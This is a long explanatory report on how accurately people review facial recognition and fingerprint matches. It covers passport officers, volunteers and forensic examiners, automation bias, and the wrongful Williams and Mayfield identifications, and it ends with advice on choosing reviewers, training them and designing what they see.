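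Most people don't realise how bad they are at matching unfamiliar faces. In their 2021 written evidence to the UK Parliament, *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, White, Towler and colleagues explain that people find the task harder than they expect and cannot tell which faces will give them trouble. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a weak reason to trust a match.

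Two standard tests show roughly how well untrained people match faces. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 people judged 89.9 per cent of pairs correctly, but the two pictures of each person came from a single session. The Kent Face Matching Test uses pictures taken almost nine months apart on average, with less control over pose and lighting, and people scored 66 per cent.

A database search makes the comparison even harder, because it selects the strangers who look most like the probe. A random group of ten people would rarely include anyone who could pass for the suspect, but a search of millions of records puts such people near the top of the list.

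### Passport staff and lists of eight faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on the candidate lists that Australian passport officers review to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software, an earlier product from Cognitec, compared each application photograph with more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's own previous passport photograph. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

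The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1 per cent of the time. Forty-eight students and members of the public, who had never done the work, scored 47.6 per cent. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud and have more training, scored 69.1 per cent.

The officers got about half of their answers wrong, even though they were working with passport photographs, which have to meet strict rules on quality. They did better than chance, since someone who answered "not there" half the time at random, and otherwise picked a face at random, would have scored about 28 per cent. But someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the officers, while finding no frauds.

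The officers had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years, and those who had served longer were no more accurate. Individual scores among passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. The specialists did better because they chose a wrong face less often. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else. There were only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the study could not separate the effect of their training from natural ability.

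The task was difficult partly because the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average. In an earlier experiment with no time limit, students scored 45.1 per cent on adults and 39.0 per cent on children, whose faces had changed more in a shorter time. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant, because every face on those lists belonged to somebody else. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the search, which could draw lookalikes from a million people.

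One unexpected result fits that explanation. People usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match, yet participants did better on applicants who were not White (52.3 per cent) than on those who were (48.1 per cent). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are White, so the software had far more White faces to search for a close lookalike. The researchers suggest this may be the cause, but did not set out to test it.

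The researchers conclude that an agency should halve a benchmark score to estimate how accurate the software and its users are together. This is only a rule of thumb, because the officers' 48.1 per cent covers lists with and without the applicant, while a benchmark usually counts only searches for people who are in the database. The officers' score also depends on how many of the lists include the applicant. The researchers cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so an officer at work would rarely see a true match, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

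### False matches from four algorithms

A list test mixes several kinds of mistake. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) isolated false matches, the kind that can put an innocent person under suspicion. They ran four commercial algorithms on good, passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and collected pairs of different people that each algorithm would have reported as a match. They then showed the pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison, without telling them the algorithm's decision.

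The researchers sorted the false matches into three bands by how strict a threshold they could pass. Pairs in the lowest band would pass at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 but fail at 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band, which were the most alike, would pass at 1 in 100,000 but fail at 1 in a million. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each band and three true pairs. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

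Volunteers caught 91.5 per cent of the false matches in the lowest band, where errors were easier to spot, and 79 per cent in the highest band, where they were hardest. They accepted only 67 per cent of the true pairs.

These two numbers have to go together, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every false match and is useless. The study combines them in a measure called d' ("d-prime"):

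d' = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 67 per cent gives 0.44 and 21 per cent gives −0.81. In the highest band, d' is about 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25, or 1.24 from the unrounded data. In the lowest band, it is 1.81. A reviewer who accepts the same share of true and false matches has a d' of zero and cannot tell them apart.

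The measure separates reviewers' ability to tell faces apart from their caution, and the volunteers leaned towards answering "different". Equally able reviewers without that leaning would have accepted about 73 per cent of the true pairs in the comparison with the highest band, but also 27 per cent of the false matches. Telling reviewers to be more careful would lead them to accept fewer false matches and fewer true pairs, much as raising the threshold does for software, but it would not make them better at telling faces apart.

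Results also differed by algorithm. The study gives d' and the leaning for each one, from which it is possible to calculate the share of false matches that volunteers accepted:

| Algorithm | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

All four algorithms had similar accuracy on the researchers' photographs, but in the highest band volunteers accepted almost twice as many of C's errors as of A's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on the same features as people, in which case the same faces would mislead both the software and the reviewer. They recommend that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well reviewers catch them.

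The recommendation is sensible, but the study is too small to rank products. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches to each band, so one very deceptive pair could account for much of the difference. About 200 people judged each set, so the figures for those pairs are precise, but they are weak evidence about the algorithm's other errors. To compare two products, an agency would need to collect dozens of false matches from each.

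### Does a strict threshold make review worse?

Stricter settings produce far fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are harder for people to catch. Edakoth and colleagues warn that this difficulty makes stricter settings riskier in uses such as policing. In a million comparisons between different people, an FMR of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches. If reviewers accepted false matches at the rates in the bottom row of the table, just under 90 would remain. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the software would produce about ten, and reviewers would accept two or three. Reviewers catch a smaller share at the stricter setting, but the final number of errors is still more than 95 per cent lower, so an agency shouldn't lower its threshold to make reviewers' work easier.

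The warning is more relevant to very large databases. To keep false matches rare in a search of 19 million records, software needs a false match rate of around one in 1.9 billion. Any false match that passes such a threshold would be much more similar than the pairs in this experiment, none of which would have passed a threshold set for one in a million. The researchers had too few photographs to find more similar pairs, and they expect reviewers would do worse on them.

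Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the volunteers' scores. The researchers chose the three highest-scoring false matches in each band, so a typical false match from the same band would probably be easier to catch. The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, while police often have to work from poor footage. Volunteers had no time limit, and most finished all 12 pairs within ten minutes. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". They might have scored higher with training, or lower if they had seen the software's result. They also compared only two faces at a time, while an investigator often has to search a long list.

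### What a reviewer removes and what a reviewer discards

Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 50 are false, and one of these volunteers reviews them all. If the false matches are as hard to spot as those in the highest band, the reviewer rejects about 40 of them and accepts about 10. The reviewer also accepts about 640 of the 950 true matches and rejects about 310. Review therefore reduces the share of false matches from 5 per cent of those reported to under 2 per cent of those accepted, but it discards almost eight true matches for every false one it removes.

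The balance changes if more of the reported matches are false, which happens when police search for people who are mostly not in the database.

| False among 1,000 reported matches | False matches rejected | True matches discarded | Share of accepted matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 310 | 2% |
| 500 | 395 | 165 | 24% |
| 900 | 711 | 33 | 74% |

In the last row, the reviewer catches nearly four in five of the false matches, yet about three in four of the matches that reach an investigator point to the wrong person. To judge how far to trust a confirmed match, the investigator needs to know both how skilled the reviewer is and how often the software's results are wrong before review.

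Reviewers probably discard fewer true matches in ordinary cases than they did in the experiment, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring true pairs that still passed the strictest threshold. An agency can recover some of the discarded matches by letting reviewers answer "inconclusive" and then asking for a better picture. If it counts every doubtful case as a rejection, as the experiment did, it will lose correct matches that its software found.

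### Blurred faces and confident reviewers

Merino and colleagues tested how well people compare faces when the probe image has very little detail. They took police custody photographs of Black and White men, then shrank one picture in each pair and enlarged it again, leaving between 5 and 30 pixels between the pupils. The other picture stayed sharp. They used an algorithm called ArcFace to pick difficult pairs, in which different men looked alike or the same man looked different. One hundred untrained students and university employees judged 320 pairs, with up to 15 seconds for each.

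| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's average certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

As resolution fell from 30 to 10 pixels, accuracy dropped by more than 15 points, but certainty dropped by only about two. The certainty score gives a full point for "yes" or "no", half a point for "probably" and nothing for "unsure". Asking these reviewers how sure they were would have given a supervisor almost no warning that the pictures had become too poor to use. Reviewers also answered faster when the pictures showed less detail.

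The study describes accuracy as at chance level at 10 pixels and below chance at 5 pixels, which probably makes people look slightly worse than they were. At 5 pixels, they scored below 50 per cent on both same-person and different-person pairs. A tendency towards one answer could not cause this, because it would raise one score while lowering the other. The likely reason is that "unsure" counted as wrong and was also recorded when time ran out. Each pair appeared at only one resolution, so some of the differences between rows may come from the pairs themselves.

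ArcFace remained accurate down to 10 pixels, where people could no longer do the task. Human reviewers working at that resolution could therefore reject many correct results and still accept false ones. However, the pictures were shrunken portraits without the shadows, motion blur or steep angles of shop camera footage, which would also make the software less accurate. The National Physical Laboratory's probes had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and Merino and colleagues quote American forensic guidance that face recognition typically works better at 64 to 128.

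Specialists also need detailed images to make accurate judgements. In an older study that Merino and colleagues summarise, the accuracy of 17 forensic experts fell from at least 94 per cent on the best images to around 50 per cent on the worst.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit after a Michigan State Police analyst reviewed stills from a shop's camera. Two algorithms returned 243 candidates each. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list, but his current licence photograph, also in the database, was on neither. The analyst noted that the image from the camera was of poor quality, but still reported several features that were "consistent" with Williams. Many men would have had features consistent with an image that showed so little detail. An agency can prevent this kind of error by setting a minimum resolution below which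 reviewers may not confirm a match.

### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint comparison is a trained profession, and its error rates are much better documented. After the FBI wrongly linked a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombing to an American lawyer, an FBI review committee called for research on examiners' accuracy. In response, the FBI sponsored *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), in which 169 practising examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. One print in each pair was a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark that a finger leaves on an object. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers drew them from searches of a database of 58 million people.

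Examiners wrongly identified someone in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people (about 0.15 per cent). They wrongly ruled out the right person in 7.5 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85 per cent of examiners made that mistake at least once. The imbalance is partly deliberate, because the profession considers a wrong identification the more serious error. No two examiners made the same wrong identification, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six.

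Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the instructions for a follow-up study, reports that the FBI's database has since grown from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion, and raises the concern that searches now return more similar wrong candidates. In the study's results, published in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), the 156 examiners wrongly identified someone in 0.2 per cent of their responses to false pairs and wrongly excluded the right person in 4.2 per cent of responses to true pairs. One participant made most of the wrong identifications, and again no two examiners made the same error of this kind.

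Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased wrong identifications. The newer rate of 0.2 per cent is not quite comparable with the 2011 rate, because it includes prints that examiners rejected as unusable and the 2011 rate does not. Without those prints, the newer rate would be between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. That is higher than in 2011, but a single careless examiner could account for the difference.

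Examiners keep these rates low partly by declining to answer. In the newer study, they called a third of the true pairs inconclusive or unusable and identified only 62.6 per cent. They could also take their time, whereas the 36 experts in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* had 20 seconds for each pair and accepted 8.5 per cent of the false ones. The 36 novices in the same experiment accepted 50 per cent of the false pairs. Both groups accepted 71 per cent of the true pairs, so under time pressure the experts were better only at rejecting false matches.

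Even a good examiner cannot identify a person whom the software leaves off the candidate list. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, describes a test in which examiners searched a database for matches to prints and made no wrong identifications. However, they reported no match for 41 per cent of the prints although the source was in the database. They missed the right candidate only twice when the search returned it, so nearly all of those failures happened because the search had left the right person out.

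A few pairs of prints produce much higher error rates than the low averages suggest. Examiners call a print from another person that is similar enough to mislead them a "close non-match". Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, expect these to become more common as databases grow, and summarise earlier studies of them. In one, 158 experts had a false identification rate of 2.2 per cent. In another, 11 of 124 examiners wrongly judged the same pair to be a match. A later study included that pair in mandatory tests for 125 Chinese agencies and found an error rate of 15.9 per cent, and 28.1 per cent for a new pair.

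If each examiner has a 28.1 per cent chance of accepting a false match, two working separately would both accept it about 8 per cent of the time. The finding that no two examiners made the same wrong identification therefore depends on which pairs the researchers chose. Eldridge and colleagues say that training and proficiency tests rarely include close non-matches. They have built a library of about 5,500 marks from 100 donors, with the most similar wrong candidates they could find in police databases. An agency that tests its examiners only on ordinary pairs will not learn how they perform on close non-matches, which are the pairs most likely to lead police to the wrong person.

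## How the machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

In most of the face experiments described so far, people compared photographs without knowing what the software had decided. A police reviewer does know, because the software picks the candidates that appear on the screen. Knowing the software's answer makes people more likely to agree with it even when it is wrong, which is the core of automation bias. People in experiments still reject many of the software's mistakes, but they catch fewer than they would alone, and the drop may be largest when the software has rarely been wrong before.

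### Seeing a verdict before deciding

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. For everyone else, each pair had a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. The labels were right only half the time, so following them could not improve anyone's score. After excluding 33 people who misjudged pairs of celebrities, the researchers compared how often volunteers answered "same":

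| Label on the pair | False matches accepted | True pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label barely changed the volunteers' ability to tell faces apart. Their d', the measure explained in the previous section, was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, and the margins of error overlapped. The label instead changed how much similarity the volunteers required before they answered "same".

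A police reviewer sees only candidates that the software rates as similar, so the most important comparison is between the "same" label and no label. Volunteers accepted 25 of every 100 false matches with the label and 19 without it. The margins of error for these figures overlap slightly, so the experiment is better evidence that labels sway people than of how much harm a "same" label does.

Labels attributed to a human had almost exactly the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's. A second reviewer who can see a colleague's answer may therefore be as biased as one who can see the software's.

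In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann found a larger effect with labels that were usually right. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students who judged 210 pairs of faces. Only 15 of the pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at passport control. In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent read "unresolved".

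The researchers asked the first group to ignore the labels, but these students still scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower on pairs with a wrong label than on pairs with a correct one. They asked the second group to check each pair carefully. When the faces belonged to different people, this group was right 70 per cent of the time with a correct label, 69 per cent with an unresolved one and 48 per cent with a wrong one. Compared with an unresolved label, a correct one barely helped them spot an impostor, while a wrong one lowered their accuracy by about 20 points.

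The 48 per cent comes from only 90 judgements, because each student saw three wrongly labelled pairs of different people. The students rejected 15 per cent of the correct "same" labels and 30 per cent of the correct "different" labels, although they knew that most labels were right.

### The assisted person against the system alone

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested whether a person and a system together do better than either alone. In five online experiments, volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and another 84 with a system's answer on the screen. The answers came from a real algorithm that had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers changed some of the answers to errors.

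Carragher, Sturman and Hancock repeated the test with 160 people and 40 pairs in each half (*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 2024). Both studies used equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs.

| System | System alone | People unaided | People with the system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (2022) | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score (2022) | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
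| Errors on pairs people find easy (2022) | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs people find hard (2022) | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor system (2022) | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Trust experiment (2024) | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |

An accurate system improved people's accuracy in every test, but on average people using it never did as well as the system alone. In the first row, the researchers had told people that the system was right 97.6 per cent of the time. It made two errors in 84 pairs, and the people it assisted made about 14. Even if they missed both of its errors, they must have overturned about 12 of its correct answers.

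Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat a system that made mistakes only on easy pairs, which at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. The participants did not beat it, and their accuracy on those pairs fell when the system's wrong answer was on the screen. This is a problem for the usual argument for human review, that a person will catch a mistake any human could see.

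Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard against false matches. In the trust experiment, people corrected an average of 1.1 of the system's two errors and overturned about 2.6 of its correct answers. They lowered the overall score even though they removed more than half of the errors. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An agency may accept losing some leads to avoid a wrongful arrest, but not if its reviewers discard correct matches and still let half of the false ones through.

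People who said they trusted the system gained more from its help but were worse at correcting its errors. The 130 who trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its help, compared with 6.25 points for the 30 who did not. Without seeing the system's answer, both groups correctly judged about 78 per cent of the pairs the system got wrong. When they saw its wrong answer, this fell to 53 per cent for those who trusted it and 67 per cent for those who did not. Each person saw only two such errors, and the comparison was not part of the planned analysis, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

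With the system's help, 37 of the 160 people did better than it did alone, and 15 of them got every pair right. Carragher and colleagues found that the people who did best with its help tended to be good at matching faces already and to trust automation. An agency may therefore gain more from choosing its reviewers carefully than from urging all of them to trust the software either more or less.

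The poor system's bad advice left people's average accuracy almost unchanged, whether or not the researchers revealed how inaccurate it was. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people did not follow it uncritically and could judge its reliability to some extent. However, a steady average does not rule out automation bias. A system that is right 55 per cent of the time pushes people towards the correct answer only slightly more often than towards the wrong one, so the gains and losses would nearly cancel out even if people followed its advice. In the Maryland experiment, too, overall accuracy hardly changed while the share of false matches people accepted rose and fell with the label.

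### Scores and criminal records

Police software often shows reviewers extra information alongside its result. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested two kinds of extra information on 149 American adults, who acted as reviewers in two mock robbery cases. Each case had a surveillance image and three candidates, presumably innocent people who resembled the robber. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, then chose one or answered "none of them".

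In one case, the researchers assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84 at random. In the other, they randomly described one man as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison during the robbery, and one as having served in the Coast Guard.

| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those choosing someone who chose him |
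|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated a face as more like the robber's when it had a higher score, but the score did not affect whom they chose. A criminal record had a weaker effect on the ratings than the score did, but a strong effect on the choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man with the criminal record, when an even split would have been 28. Another 22 chose the man who could not have committed the crime because he had been in prison.

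These results don't prove that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. The candidates were White in the case with scores and Black in the case with background information, and most participants were White, so the candidates' race could account for some of the difference. All three scores were also high, and even an 84 may have looked like an endorsement. Many participants paid little attention. When asked to pick the true statements from a list of six about the candidates, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes.

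The participants' readiness to pick anyone also matters more here than the bias. In the case with scores, 74 per cent of participants accused an innocent man, and 57 per cent did in the other. Background information helped determine which innocent man they accused. The background check that New York police run before a supervisor approves a match could have the same effect.

A real score, unlike a random one, also contains useful information, because a value just above the threshold is a reason for caution. But adding a similarity score to the verdict made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. The case for hiding scores, which the next section discusses, is therefore based more on the risk of bias than on proof that scores cause wrong identifications.

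### When false matches are rare

People who rarely see false matches come to expect true ones. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger demonstrated this in 2014 by varying how often paired photographs showed different people. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatched than when half were. Airport baggage screeners have the same difficulty with weapons, which they rarely see.

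The expectation can improve a reviewer's overall accuracy while making the review less useful. The reviewer in the previous section, who leans towards neither answer, accepts 73 per cent of true matches and 27 per cent of false ones. If 97 per cent of the system's matches are true and this reviewer starts to lean towards "same" by 0.4 standard deviations, the reviewer accepts 85 per cent of the true matches but also 41 per cent of the false ones. A supervisor who checks only overall accuracy would see it rise from 73 to 84 per cent.

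Whether the effect favours false matches depends on how the system is used. In the Western Australian trial, only about 3 per cent of live alerts were incorrect, so officers had good reason to expect each one to be right. In a retrospective search with no threshold, nearly every candidate is the wrong person, so reviewers may learn to reject candidates too readily.

In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, the system's errors were rare as well. Students first judged 140 pairs with no wrong labels, and for the first 70 they were told after each answer whether they had been right. They then judged another 70 pairs, some with wrong labels. In these, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for pairs of different people, and 25 points lower for pairs of the same person. In the second experiment, which had wrong labels throughout, the gaps were 22 and 18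 points.

The pattern fits the idea that a good record makes people less watchful, but the evidence is weak. Each student saw only one pair of different people with a wrong label in those last 70, so the 39-point gap is based on 30 judgements of such pairs. The difference in accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs between the second and third experiments could also be due to chance.

In three experiments that came closer to real use, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*) showed participants the actual answers of a highly accurate system. The faces reflected London's ethnic mix, and only one pair in ten was a mismatch. Participants were better at detecting these rare mismatches with the system's help. But those who saw only its verdict were more inclined to answer "same" than those who also saw its similarity score,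 and were overconfident on difficult pairs. No participant was as accurate as the system, which made no errors on these faces. The experiments therefore show that people benefit when the system is right about a rare mismatch, but not whether they would notice if it were wrong about one.

### List order and the Mayfield case

In 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues tested whether the order of the candidate list affects fingerprint examiners. They reordered search results before passing them to 23 examiners as part of the examiners' normal casework. According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and identified it more often, whether or not it was the right one. A person could therefore come under suspicion partly because of where their print appeared on the list. An examiner who has looked hard at the top of the list could also miss the right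 print further down by giving it less attention.

List order cannot explain the best-known fingerprint error, because the man wrongly identified was fourth on the list. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database and got a list of 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, and a second examiner and a unit chief confirmed the identification. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent two weeks in custody. An examiner appointed by the court also identified the print as his, on the same day that Spanish police told the FBI it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

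Four examiners had agreed, but their answers were not independent pieces of evidence, because they all judged the same unusually deceptive pair of prints and the last three knew that the FBI had already made an identification. The US Justice Department's Inspector General, who reviewed the case in 2006, found that the examiners had also let Mayfield's print influence what they saw in the print from the bag, interpreting unclear details as features because his print had features in those places.

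In the studies described earlier, one pair misled 28.1 per cent of examiners. Even on that pair, four people working separately would all make the mistake only about once in 160 times. Agreement adds much less assurance when later reviewers know the earlier answer, so an agency that counts signatures on a form may greatly overestimate its protection against error.

The case also contains evidence that reviewers can resist the influence of an earlier identification. Spanish examiners knew of the FBI's identification when they compared the prints in April, and they rejected it. Mayfield's background did not cause the original error, because the first examiners did not know that he was a Muslim or that he had once represented a man convicted of terrorism offences. But the Inspector General concluded that these facts probably made the FBI slower to reconsider after the Spanish objected.

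### Do trained staff resist?

The face experiments in this section used students and members of the public, who had little training and nothing at stake. Professionals may do better. Forensic examiners can spend days or weeks on a comparison, while most of the Maryland volunteers finished the whole task within 15 minutes. Stewart and Kukucka also cite evidence that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match. Their caution would protect some innocent candidates even if the software's answer swayed examiners as much as anyone else.

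It is less clear that training protects against the bias itself. In a small experiment by Dror and David Charlton in 2006, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier decisions on the same prints after the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how easily experts and novices are biased. In that study, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students, but the participants assessed a mock crime scene rather than comparing faces.

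Job title is not a reliable guide to skill either. As the previous section described, White and colleagues found passport officers no more accurate than students on candidate lists. Carragher and Hancock describe a study by Rebecca Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the lists grew longer. A longer list gives a professional more chances to accept a lookalike, apart from any errors caused by the software's scores and rankings.

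Daily use could make professionals rely on the software more than volunteers do. In the trust experiment, people's average trust in the system rose from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10 after only 40 pairs, and 14 of the 30 who had not trusted it said afterwards that it had helped them. A border officer may see thousands of correct answers between errors. By contrast, half of the Maryland labels and a fifth of those in Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments were wrong, which repeatedly reminded participants to be careful.

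The fingerprint results suggest that the software's answer may influence even experts, but they don't show how large the effect is for trained face reviewers. To measure it, an agency would have to give its own staff false matches the software has actually produced, with and without the software's answer, and compare how many they accept.

Many of the people who run these searches have had no training, so the volunteers in these experiments are a fair comparison for them. According to a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

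## Setting up a review procedure

An agency can limit the software's influence on its reviewers by deciding in advance who reviews, what they see and how they record their answers. The evidence best supports testing reviewers on the task they will do and collecting their separate judgements before combining them. The evidence is weakest for short training courses, the measure agencies use most.

### Choosing reviewers

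In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues compared the main kinds of reviewer. They gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 57 forensic face examiners, 30 reviewers who make quicker decisions in jobs such as visa checks, 13 super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces), 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from −3 for "different people" to +3 for "same person".

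The face examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and students. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes*, by study co-author David White, puts average error rates at over 30 per cent for students and under 10 per cent for face examiners and reviewers. Nine of the 87 examiners and reviewers got a perfect score, as did three super-recognisers with no specialist training. But every group included people who did little better than guessing.

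Super-recognisers also do well on candidate lists. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them scored 76 per cent on a passport-office list task, against 69 per cent for forensic examiners and 46 per cent for students. With so few people, the gap between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, warn that researchers disagree on how to define and identify super-recognisers, so an agency should ask for a test score rather than accept the label.

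The best test for selecting reviewers is probably a sample of the work they will do. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students several standard tests and a copy of the passport candidate-list task, then had them repeat the task a week later with new faces. Scores on the first attempt predicted scores on the second better (a correlation of 0.60) than the Glasgow Face Matching Test did (0.46). Choosing the people with the highest scores produced only modest gains, and averaging their answers added more.

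### Training courses

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses for police, passport and border staff. They tested four of the courses by measuring trainees' accuracy before and after, and comparing the change with a control group's.

| Course | People trained | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | None on three tests |
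| Half a day in person | 204 Australian government staff | None on three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 British police staff | Small gain on good photographs, none on casework images |

After the three-day course, police staff got 72 per cent of the casework pairs right, while students who had not taken it got 71 per cent. The half-day course did not improve average scores, but 93 per cent of participants believed they had improved. A course like that may make an agency's reviewers more confident without reducing their mistakes.

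Other kinds of training may still help. The study did not test the long mentoring and feedback on decisions that forensic examiners also get. These may contribute to the examiners' advantage, although some of it may come from talent they already had. *When experience does not promote expertise* recommends practice with feedback on varied images of the same person and of different people. An agency can provide this using cases whose answers it knows, then test whether its staff improve.

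The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose members include the FBI and the Metropolitan Police, publishes guidelines that agencies widely treat as best practice. It recommends teaching facial anatomy, image science, the principles of comparison, biometric systems and the law. Towler and colleagues point out that the guidelines cite no research showing that such training works. They found short courses ineffective even though the courses complied with the guidelines.

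FISWG's comparison method is more useful as a procedure. It combines a list of facial features with four steps. The examiner studies each image (analysis), compares the features (comparison), reaches a conclusion (evaluation) and has a second examiner check it (verification). *Forensic Facial Comparison* recommends sorting images by quality first. It also says the studies supporting the method need to extend to women, make-up and face masks.

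### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer needs the images and the dates they were taken, because a face can change a great deal in ten years. The similarity score, rank, name, criminal record and any earlier reviewer's answer can sway the judgement without showing anything about the face. Somebody else should keep this information from the reviewer until the reviewer has recorded an answer.

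Hiding the software's answer from reviewers is safer than telling them to ignore it. In Fysh and Bindemann's study, students followed wrong labels even after being told to disregard them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that covering part of the face made people less accurate and more dependent on the algorithm, but no less confident. They apparently didn't notice these effects, so a reviewer's assurance that the score had no influence is weak evidence.

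Masking hides the system's answer from reviewers, even though a good system's answer usually makes people more accurate, as the previous section described. An agency can still use the score by considering it after the reviewer has finished. Masking is also never complete, because reviewers know that software picked the faces they are reviewing.

A reviewer should write down what is visible in the probe before looking at the candidates. Otherwise a clear custody photograph can suggest a scar or an ear shape that the blurred probe doesn't show. Mayfield's print misled the FBI's examiners in the same way. The candidates should then appear one at a time in random order. Balsdon and colleagues used this layout, followed by a screen where people could see all the candidates together and change their ratings. They did not compare it with a ranked list, so the case for it rests on evidence that people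 favour whatever is at the top.

### How many candidates, and how much time

Long lists include a few more of the right people and many more wrong ones. Noyes and Hill report in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* that lists of more than 100 faces led to more false alarms, fewer correct matches and lower confidence in Heyer's study, mentioned in the previous section.

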